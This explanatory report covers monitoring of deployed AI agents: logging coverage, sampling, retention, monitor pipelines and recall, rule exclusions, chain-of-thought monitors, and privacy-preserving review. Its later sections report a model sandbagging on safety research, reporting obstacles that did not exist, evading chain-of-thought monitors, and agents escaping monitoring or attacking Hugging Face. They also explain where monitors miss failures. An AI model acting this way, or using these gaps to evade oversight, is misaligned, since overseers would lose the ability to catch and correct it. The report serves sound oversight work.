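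Suppose engineers delete 1,000 marked files in a test account and 985 of the deletions reach the log, a loss rate of 1.5%. If only 80% of those entries include the file's name, 788 of the 1,000 deletions have a usable record. Nian and colleagues separate these two measures because a log can include every action and still lack the details needed to reconstruct them.

Even if all 1,000 entries arrived, the true loss rate could be as high as 0.3%, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of losing none. This calculation assumes that the system loses entries independently, but an outage can lose thousands at once, so 30 or 40 test deletions a day for a month are more informative than 1,000 in one hour. The tests should also include refused requests, retries and approvals, which ordinary traces rarely record as separate stages.

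Test events check logging only for actions the engineers thought of. To check it for real actions, the company can compare two independent records. Say the storage log contains 40,000 deletions made with agents' logins, the agents' tool log contains 39,400, and 39,200 appear in both. The tool log has missed 800 deletions, or 2% of those in the storage log. If most of the 800 came from one server, faulty logging there is a likely cause. If they came from scripts, the company needs to record file activity as well as tool calls. The 200 entries that appear only in the tool log may be requests the storage service refused, or deletions the storage log missed. The comparison would not detect a deletion missing from both logs, so the two should not depend on the same server or software.

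This comparison works only if entries share identifiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each entry include IDs for the overall task, the step and the step that triggered it, along with the calling agent, its authorisation, the time and the outcome. To test the links, engineers can pick 500 deletions from the storage log and try to trace each one to a session and a customer's confirmation. If they can trace only 450, nobody can judge whether the other 50 (10%) were authorised.

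Differences between clocks can also make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose a customer confirms a deletion and the agent carries it out two seconds later, but the storage service's clock is three seconds slow. The deletion will be recorded one second before the confirmation, so a permitted action will look like a failure. Engineers can detect this by sending a test event that both systems record and comparing the times. For events close together, the ID of the triggering step is a better guide to their order than the clock.

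### Sampling and retention

Storing every record costs money. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals, and half reported a surprise bill for such data this year, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*. Companies can save money by keeping only some sessions or deleting records sooner.

If the company in the worked example keeps a random 10% of its sessions, it keeps on average 10 of the month's 100 failures. A monitor with 80% recall that examines only the stored sessions will flag eight of them. The company can keep more failures by running the monitor before it discards anything, then storing all 1,080 flagged sessions and a random 10% of the other 998,920. The flagged sessions contain 80 failures and the random sample contains two more on average, so the company keeps 82 failures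 instead of 10, while storing about 101,000 sessions instead of 100,000. It still keeps only about 10% of the failures of any kind the monitor doesn't look for.

Sampling does even more damage when a failure involves several sessions. If a company keeps a random 10% of sessions, the chance of keeping all three sessions in a misuse pattern is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Keeping every session from a random 10% of accounts raises the chance to one in ten, provided the pattern stays within one account. The same arithmetic applies to sampling steps within a session. A typical run has tens to a few hundred recorded steps, according to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), and an investigator may need three specific steps, such as the request, the confirmation and the deletion. A company that samples should therefore keep or discard whole sessions.

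Deleting records early can erase the evidence of a fault before anyone reports it. Suppose the company deletes records after 30 days, and customers notice missing files only after 60. If the agent deleted files without permission for one month, until an update happened to fix the fault, the company has no records of the 100 failures when the first complaint arrives. If the fault continued, there have been about 200 failures by day 60. The company can study the most recent 100, but it can't tell from its logs when the problem began or who the first 100 affected customers were. With 10% sampling as well, it has records of about 10 of the 200.

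The retention period has to cover the longest expected delay before someone notices the failure, plus the time it takes to stop automatic deletion. If that delay is 60 days and staff need 10 days to stop deletion, records must be kept for at least 70 days. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep records for six months, which would be enough in this case but not if the failure could go unnoticed until a customer opens an archive once a year.

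Keeping everything for longer also exposes more private data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends limits on who can see records and how long the company keeps them, and a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. One compromise is to keep full transcripts briefly and a compact record of actions for longer. If the system produces a million transcripts a month at 500 kilobytes each, a month of them needs 500 gigabytes. If a list of each transcript's tool calls, confirmations, IDs and times takes 5 kilobytes, a year of these lists needs only 60 gigabytes. After 60 days, the company could still identify every unauthorised deletion, though it might not be able to explain why the agent made it.

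*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) offers some evidence on what to put in the compact record. It tested how well software could link related attacks across agents' sessions when logs were incomplete. Randomly removing tool events weakened the links gradually, and removing prompts weakened them more in traces from real agent frameworks. The paper recommends keeping the order of tool calls and, where privacy rules allow, a minimal prompt or session summary.

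Few things can replace a lost record. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text agents generate, so that an investigator can later tell which agent wrote which part. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in tests with four to six agents. But the company must install the method before the failure, and it can't show whether an agent had permission to act.

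## Automated monitors that read the records

The AI companies that have described their monitoring pass session logs through several automated steps before a human reviewer sees anything, and each step can filter out some of the failures that reach it.

### From a stored session to an escalation

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from a research group on AI governance, describes the basic arrangement at AI companies, which is a form of triage: an AI model flags suspicious transcripts and people review the flags. In the worked example, the full pipeline could have six steps:

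1. Software selects the sessions to examine. Sessions that never reached the log drop out here.
2. A cheap filter scans every selected session and discards those with no sign of the failure, such as sessions in which nothing was ever deleted.
3. An AI model reads the remaining transcripts and flags those in which a deletion appears to lack permission.
4. Later filters merge duplicate flags, rank the rest by severity and discard the weakest.
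5. A person examines the flags that are left.
6. If the person confirms a failure, they escalate it to someone who can stop the agent or restore the files.

Suppose the cheap filter passes 50,000 of the million sessions, including 95 of the 100 failures. About one in 530 of the remaining sessions is then a failure, compared with one in 10,000 before filtering. If the AI model flags 84% of the failures it reads and 2% of the harmless sessions, it produces about 80 true flags and 1,000 false ones. The filter and model together therefore have the same 80% recall and 0.1% false-alarm rate as the original example, but the company pays for the AI model to read only 5% of the sessions.

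About 7% of these 1,080 flags are real, which is a good result by the standards of computer security. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security team that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule but had a legitimate business explanation. A deletion monitor would produce the same kind of false alarm if a customer approved a deletion by phone, because the transcript would contain no approval.

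If the later filters remove half of the 1,000 false flags and 10% of the 80 true ones, reviewers have 572 flags to read instead of 1,080, and about 13% of them are real. The filters would also discard eight failures a month that the monitor had found.

### Multiplying the stages

The 80% recall describes the monitor alone. To find the share of failures that reach someone who can act, the company has to multiply the rates for all the stages. The other three rates below are also invented for the example.

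| Stage | Share of arriving failures it keeps | Failures left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of sessions (coverage) | 90% | 90 |
| Monitor (cheap filter and AI model) | 80% | 72 |
| Later filters | 90% | 65 |
| Recognition by human reviewers | 85% | 55 |

The product, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85, is about 0.55, so the company fails to escalate 45 of the 100 failures, although no stage loses more than a fifth of what it receives. Even a monitor with 100% recall would raise the number escalated only from 55 to 69, and perfect reviewers would raise it to 65. To escalate 80, the company would need each of the four stages to keep about 95% of what it receives.

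Each rate must describe the failures that reach its stage. If the later filters discard mostly subtle cases, for instance, the reviewers receive mostly obvious ones and may recognise more than 85% of them. A company can avoid this by sending seeded failures through the whole pipeline and counting how many are escalated.

Outsiders can't yet do this calculation for real companies. According to GovAI, Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag seeded failures, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish their coverage for each type of deployment, the share of seeded failures that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the detection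 lag.

### Four kinds of monitor

The overall recall depends heavily on what does the reading in the second and third steps.

| Monitor | What it needs | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A written pattern and reliable log fields | Failures its author didn't foresee, and cases that depend on context |
| Trained classifier | Labeled examples of failures and harmless sessions | New products or tasks that differ from its examples |
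| AI-model judge | A description of the failure and a transcript | Transcripts in which the agent gives a convincing but false account |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | Access to readable reasoning | Sessions where the model writes little reasoning, or reasoning that leaves out what mattered |

A rule for the worked example might flag any deletion without a confirmation ID. It takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time for the same record. However, it can't determine whether a customer who wrote "clear out the old drafts" had authorised the deletion of a particular file.

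An AI-model judge can address that question because it reads the conversation. It also needs no labeled examples, which helps when confirmed failures are scarce. But it is much slower. In one comparison, a small classifier took 1.19 milliseconds per run and an AI judge took about four seconds. Handling one session at a time, the classifier would need 20 minutes for a million sessions and the judge would need 46 days. The company could run many copies of the judge at once, but it would have to pay for them.

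A chain-of-thought monitor is usually an AI judge that receives the agent's written reasoning, either alone or with other records. Its special weakness is that the model under review produces the evidence.

### Why a simple classifier beat AI judges

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is the source of the speed comparison. It tested monitors on false success, which is when an agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

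The main data came from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. After each run, a program checks whether the database is in the right state, so the agent's words can't affect the result. Agents built on eight model families produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. The agent claimed success in 616 of the failed runs.

Advani compared a lightweight text classifier, which weighs the words and word pairs in a run, with AI judges. The strongest judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5 when given the transcript without the agent's closing message. When each monitor flagged the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and this judge found 13%.

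Those two figures exaggerate the gap because they come from different sets of runs. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's set and about 45% of the judge's. If 45 runs in 100 are false successes, a judge that flags only ten of the 100 can't find more than 22% of them. A fairer measure is AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. The classifier scored 0.83 and the judge 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the classifier was still clearly better.

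The judges mistook confident language for evidence that the work was done. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored runs with words such as "successfully" about 0.3 points closer to "completed" than runs in which the agent admitted a problem, regardless of what had happened. An agent that honestly reported a problem therefore looked worse than one that falsely claimed success. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification didn't help.

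Advani found a similar error in AppWorld, a test in which agents operate personal apps through code and write no closing message. The judges took a long series of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. The classifier had learned from correctly labeled runs that this pattern often indicated failure.

When Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. A simpler version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 when given 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain. At the 10% flag rate, half of the classifier's flags were false. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

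The company in the worked example couldn't copy this set-up directly, because flagging 10% of its sessions would leave its reviewers with 100,000 to read. It could instead check the agent's claims against an independent record, such as the storage log. These checks may also discourage false claims. In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result for itself, false successes made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks. Telecom is only one domain, so other differences may explain the low figure.

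### Exclusions that nobody removes

A rule that checks the storage log will also raise false alarms. Staff often respond by adding exclusions, which stop the rule from alerting on certain events, such as deletions in folders named "temp". Each exclusion may be reasonable, but together they can hide a growing share of real failures.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured how exclusions build up in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for finding attacks in security logs. They examined 8,234 revisions over nine years and found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. By their estimate, 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when the rule was the only one covering a particular attack method.

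Adding an exclusion takes one line, but removing it requires someone to know why it was added and whether that reason still applies. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also suggest that exclusions persist because people usually review a rule when it has raised an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alert that would have led someone to reconsider it.

This could reduce recall while raising precision. Suppose that staff in the worked example add one exclusion a month, and that each one hides 25 false alarms and one real failure a month. If they withdraw exclusions at the SigmaHQ rate, one for every 5.4 added, about 29 will be in force after three years. Assuming the exclusions don't overlap, false alarms will have fallen from 1,000 a month to 275, and failures caught from 80 to 51. Precision will have risen from 7% to 16%. A manager who tracks only precision and workload would think the monitor had improved,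 although its recall had dropped from 80% to 51%.

This example extrapolates from the evidence. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured the text of security rules, not recall, and the public collection they used may differ from one company's private rules. They did not study AI monitors, but an AI judge's instructions could accumulate exceptions in the same way.

The company can limit the problem by recording a reason and an expiry date for each exclusion. It can also keep the original rule running silently and have people read a sample of what the exclusions hid. In the example, the exclusions hide 754 sessions a month, including 29 failures. Reviewers who read a random 100 of them would find about four failures, enough to show that something was wrong. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting with the exclusions that are broadest and easiest to match.

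### Checking before an action or after it

The monitoring that GovAI describes is offline, meaning it examines actions after the agent has taken them. A company can also place a monitor between the agent and its tools, so the monitor can stop an action before it runs.

False alarms matter much more when a monitor can block actions. If a session contains 50 actions and the monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless ones, the chance of at least one wrong stop is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. The monitor would therefore interrupt roughly 49,000 of the million sessions each month. A judge that takes four seconds per action would also add more than three minutes to every session.

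Checking only the dangerous actions solves most of this. If the agent makes 40,000 deletions a month and the monitor checks only those, the same 0.1% rate produces about 40 wrong stops, and the four-second delay applies only to deletions.

A blocking monitor has less information than a later review because it must decide before the rest of the run has happened. If an agent misunderstands a request and deletes 300 files one at a time, the mistake may become clear only at the fiftieth deletion. A company that can afford both should therefore use a fast check before each deletion and a slower review of the whole session.

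It can also run the slower monitor while the agent is still working. This can prevent the other 250 deletions, although it can't undo the first 50. OpenAI's monitor for customers of its GPT-6 Astra model can pause or end an agent's activity in this way, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI accepts that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

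### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

OpenAI uses both approaches on the agents its employees run through Codex, its coding tool. Every internal Codex session must use a reviewer called Auto-Review, which can block actions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). A separate monitor examines whole runs for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the user or company intended. It receives the inputs, chain of thought, tool calls and their results, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools, including training and tests. Coverage was still incomplete in October 2026, when Help Net Security reported that some workloads launched by OpenAI's agents had run without monitoring.

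OpenAI designed the monitor's first layer to have higher recall than the second. The system assigns each suspected problem a priority, and only the highest priority pages the security team immediately. This later filter can cause a delay even when the monitor has detected the failure. In OpenAI's tests with deliberate sabotage, the production system sometimes failed to assign the highest priority.

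OpenAI also grades behaviour by severity, from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. To compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks and had each model regenerate the final turn in a simulated workspace. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at level 3 and 73 of Sol's. It also flagged 13.6% of Astra's runs, more than 7,000, at level 1 or 2. A company that sent every flag to a person would soon overwhelm its reviewers.

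The drop from 73 flags to 34 is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Astra misbehaved half as often, because true flags would also halve if the monitor's recall were half as high on Astra's runs. Recall may have been lower, because in OpenAI's other tests Astra's behaviour was generally harder to detect than Sol's, even for a monitor that could read both reasoning and actions.

### Relying on written reasoning

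OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Companies that use chain-of-thought monitors therefore have to decide how much to rely on them.

The main argument for using written reasoning is that it can reveal why an agent acted. A storage log shows that an agent deleted a file, while the reasoning may show whether the agent misread the request or knew that it lacked permission, which are faults that need different repairs. Reasoning matters even more for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, because a deliberate failure may look the same as a genuine one from the actions alone. In OpenAI's general tests of monitoring, monitors that received the reasoning did substantially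 better than those that received only actions.

Chain-of-thought transcripts can also help people investigate an incident. Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that not having them would have greatly hindered the work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

Until recently, there was also good evidence that models couldn't easily manipulate their reasoning. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study led by OpenAI in which researchers asked 13 models to change how they reasoned, for instance by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases.

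Astra has weakened that argument. When its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 13 models' scores weren't limited to that length, so they aren't directly comparable. Astra also tends to write less reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning for a monitor to examine, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

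A model's written reasoning can also mislead when the model isn't trying to hide anything. In Advani's experiment, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest share of false successes. It wrote long reasoning before it answered, but used that reasoning to argue that the action should have worked and didn't check whether it had.

OpenAI said in its defence in September that the worrying results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to avoid detection. Later evidence makes this less reassuring. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account that during safety research Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform and the monitors flagged nothing, though OpenAI had no evidence that the behaviour was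 strategic. OpenAI also found that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Some outside experts fear that Astra's architecture will encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning people can't read at all (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture didn't cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning, but it hasn't found the cause.

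Chain-of-thought monitoring is still useful despite these results. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text. A specialised monitor that received both the reasoning and the actions caught almost all of Astra's attempts at hidden sabotage. Highly destructive actions often gave enough evidence without the reasoning. For a failure such as an unauthorised deletion, a company can therefore build its monitor mainly around the actions and use the reasoning as extra evidence.

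The company can measure how much the monitor depends on reasoning by running it twice on the same known failures, once with the chain of thought and once without. If recall falls from 80% to 72%, catching eight failures a month depends on the model continuing to write useful reasoning. The company should repeat this test whenever it changes the model. It may also have no reasoning to test. The AI Security Institute used Astra through the customer interface, which supplies summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long runs.

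Sandbagging is much harder to catch when the model's reasoning is uninformative. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on coding tasks but didn't tell it to hide this, the first layer of the production monitor caught less than half of the cases. Reading transcripts more closely may not help if the evidence is in neither the reasoning nor the actions. OpenAI measured the underperformance in safety research by giving Astra matched coding tasks and changing only the stated purpose. Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as capabilities research, and about 10% when it was described as safety research.

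## Monitoring content that no person may read

People normally check a monitor by reading some of the sessions it flagged, but some contracts forbid even this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that under zero data retention, the company keeps no copy of a customer's content, and its staff can't see that content even when software flags it.

In the worked example, the monitor flags 1,080 sessions a month, and reviewers who read them would find 80 true failures. If nobody may read them, the company can't tell whether 8 or 800 of them are true failures, so it can't calculate the monitor's precision. It also loses the confirmed cases it would have used to correct the monitor.

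The promise has exceptions. OpenAI must by law report child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as possible cases for manual review. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention. Some features also fall outside the arrangement. Batch processing, for example, stores data for 29 days, and zero-retention customers can still use it. A company should check the terms before concluding that review is impossible.

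### How Clio summarises conversations

One way to learn something from unreadable conversations is to show analysts only descriptions of large groups of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and extracts attributes such as its language and topic. It writes the topic as a short summary without private details.
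2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again leaving out private details.
5. A model audits the descriptions and removes every cluster that still contains private information.

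In one example, a user asks how to make a father character for Minecraft. Clio summarises the request and puts it in a cluster about video game development, which analysts can find within a hierarchy of broader topics. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each. Long agent sessions would cost far more.

Because Clio produces free text, its designers couldn't easily give a mathematical guarantee of privacy. They tested it instead and found no private information in the final clusters from 5,000 conversations.

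To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, across 20 broad categories, so that they would know the topics in advance. Clio formed its own clusters and then assigned each one to a category. It reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing, and with more than 92% accuracy in every language. On a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 categories of harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think Claude's tendency to avoid such topics explains part of the drop, along with some overlap between the categories.

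These results are good evidence that Clio can recover broad topics, but weaker evidence that it could find a particular failure. Claude both wrote and summarised the test conversations, which may have made them easier to sort than real ones.

Anthropic staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main errors were in long conversations, where the summary sometimes omitted some of the user's requests. This weakness could matter a great deal for agents, because a session may contain one unauthorised deletion among hundreds of ordinary steps. The review depended on staff being able to read the conversations and excluded zero-retention accounts, so nobody has checked whether the summaries are equally accurate there.

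### Why a minimum cluster size hides rare failures

The minimum cluster size prevents Clio from describing a single identifiable person, but it also hides rare events. Suppose Clio examines 100,000 sessions from the worked example and discards clusters of fewer than 50 sessions. The sample contains about 10 unauthorised deletions, so Clio would discard even a cluster made up of all of them.

The failures probably wouldn't be grouped together, because Clio groups conversations by topic. It would put a session with a wrongly deleted invoice among others about bookkeeping, and one with a wrongly deleted photograph among others about photographs. Processing all 1,000,000 sessions would bring the number of failures to 100, above the minimum, but they would still be scattered across topics. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't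 prove that a behaviour is absent.

A direct question, such as "Did the agent delete anything without permission?", avoids the scattering because the software can count the answers, but rarity remains a problem. If Claude answered the question for 250,000 sessions with the worked example's error rates, it would say "yes" for about 20 sessions with true failures and 250 harmless ones. With no failures, the count would still be about 250, and it would typically vary by about 16 in either direction by chance. An analyst who can't read the 270 sessions has little way of knowing whether any failures occurred.

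For safety investigations, Anthropic removes some of the privacy protections: it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, links results to accounts and lets a few authorised staff read flagged conversations. In one investigation, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinating and banned them. Because staff had to confirm Clio's lead, this success doesn't show how well the method works when no one can investigate further. These investigations, too, excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

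### Outside researchers and Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". In spring 2026 the company let three outside groups use the tool for their own research, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). A Stanford laboratory studied how people work with AI, an Oxford laboratory studied how they feel while using it, and METR estimated how much time coding agents save.

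Each group wrote questions, such as whether Claude pushes back on the user, and Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received only clusters and counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the samples came from individual users on free and paid plans, not business customers. Anthropic reviewed every cluster before sharing it and edited or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of each group's clusters, mostly to avoid revealing ways around its safeguards. The researchers could publish unfavourable findings.

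The researchers couldn't compare Claude's answers with the conversations, so they first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had distorted them. Anthropic acknowledges that "these errors are hard to catch" because no one can read the underlying conversations.

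METR had a better check for one of its measures, comparing Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with actual times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated. Few questions can be checked this way, because their answers have rarely been recorded elsewhere.

Anthropic warns that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to conversation topics. They don't cover judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, so they can't support Oxford's early finding that people tend to be more positive when Claude is warm. Claude also tends to find a fault when a question assumes one. If the question is "What did the assistant do wrong?", every conversation will seem to contain a mistake unless Claude can answer "nothing notable". The cluster descriptions can also exaggerate, for example by calling agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy".

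Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so Anthropic advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is and recommends fixed categories instead. A company could reasonably use Insights to discover what kinds of failure to look for, but would need another method to count them.

Outsiders have tested the tool's privacy more directly than its accuracy. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released clusters and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will protect privacy better but hide more of the rare failures.

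### Risks that appear only across sessions

Deleting each session after processing it also makes misuse harder to detect when the evidence is spread over several sessions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest an attack.

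Anthropic's first answer was to require 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, which it has done since 9 June 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). By default, no staff member can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can read content that software has flagged. A log they can't alter records each access. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* applied the rule to six models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

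OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. The customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related sessions together and send OpenAI an alert with a category and severity but no content. OpenAI uses the alert to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert, can investigate it, and may share the content to appeal OpenAI's decision.

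This protects confidentiality but makes mistakes harder to resolve. A security tester with a bank's permission to attack its systems and a criminal using a stolen login might both trigger an alert for severe cyber misuse. OpenAI can't tell them apart without more information from the bank. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details, including about how it would handle false alarms.

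OpenAI promised a technical white paper in September. Web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found neither the paper nor any error rates for the system, though they may have missed something. Without error rates, outsiders cannot judge how many attacks the system catches.

Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's retention rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that can store the monitored data in the customer's cloud account. Software would analyse a rolling window of traffic and send its flags to the customer, with no need for review by Anthropic staff.

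| | 30-day retention (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | With the customer, or at OpenAI under the customer's keys | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses |
| Who can read flagged content | A few approved reviewers | The customer | The customer, if it chooses fully automated review |
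| What the AI developer gets from a flag | Access to the content | Category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |
| Status | In force since June 2026, with temporary exemptions | Rollout planned from September 2026 | Phased rollout planned from autumn 2026 |

Retention makes false alarms easiest to check, because the developer's own reviewers can read the flagged content. None of the three arrangements measures recall by itself.

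The temporary exemptions may also make some attacks harder to detect. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply, but Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will succeed.

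### Checking a monitor without reading customers' content

A company can still test such a monitor by sending invented sessions (synthetic traffic), some with failures planted on purpose, through the same protected system. To test whether the monitor catches risks that span sessions, staff need to spread the evidence over several days and accounts.

Recall measured on synthetic traffic applies only to failures like the invented ones, as with any seeded failures. Synthetic traffic can also miss unexpected false alarms. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons, an error few people would think to test for.

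They found it by comparing two automated judgements. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. Clusters with high ratings but few flags indicated possible misses by the classifiers, including translations of sexually explicit text. An analyst can make this comparison from cluster descriptions alone, but it assumes that Claude's ratings are correct and cannot reveal a failure that both systems overlook.

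Records of actions can provide firmer evidence. In a study of its coding tool, Anthropic checked a classifier's labels against the tool's activity data and found recorded code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. That figure is similar to precision, but it doesn't measure how many sessions with code changes the classifier missed.

To find failures the monitor missed, the company has to start from the records. In the worked example, it could list every deletion in the storage log that has no confirmation ID, then count how many the monitor flagged. If the customer lets it use the log, the company could find these failures without anyone reading a conversation. This method doesn't work for failures that consist only of words, such as advice on planning an attack.

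Some customers may agree to let reviewers read their sessions, including those the monitor passed. This provides real cases, but these customers may differ from those who refuse. Hospitals and banks, for example, may be the least willing to consent and the most exposed to certain failures. Failures are also rare, so even with consent, a random sample of the sessions the monitor passed would seldom contain one.

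Customers can also judge the alerts themselves and report the results. Anthropic agrees that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms, and the customer's staff may understand the context better than the developer's would. But not every customer will reply. Suppose customers report on half of the 1,080 alerts and confirm 40 as real. Precision is about 4% if none of the other 540 are real, and about 54% if all of them are.

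How reliable the replies are depends on the type of failure. A customer has good reason to confirm that a thief used its login or that an agent deleted its files, but much less reason to confirm that its own managers planned a fraud. Customers may also report failures that never triggered an alert, so the company learns of some that its monitoring missed, but only the kind customers notice.

Outside auditors could examine content inside the protected environment and take out only totals. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from OpenAI, Tetali discusses technology that could support this. Confidential computing processes data in a part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of which software is running there. Attestation could show that the approved monitor processed the data, but a monitor with 20% recall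 would pass that check as easily as one with 80%. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

If the contract allows auditors to read sessions, they can concentrate on likely misses. Suppose a second, more sensitive monitor selects 3,000 sessions that the first one passed, and the auditors find 12 failures among them. The first monitor caught 80 failures, so there were at least 92 in total, and its recall can't be higher than 87%. It could be much lower, because the auditors haven't read the sessions that both monitors passed. If the contract bars auditors from reading sessions too, they can export only the number of disagreements between the monitors, and they can't tell which monitor was right.

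## Test results used in place of observing deployment

Developers rely on proxy evaluations before a release because an unreleased version has no sessions for a monitor to examine. A company may also use them after release if privacy terms keep people from reading the real sessions.

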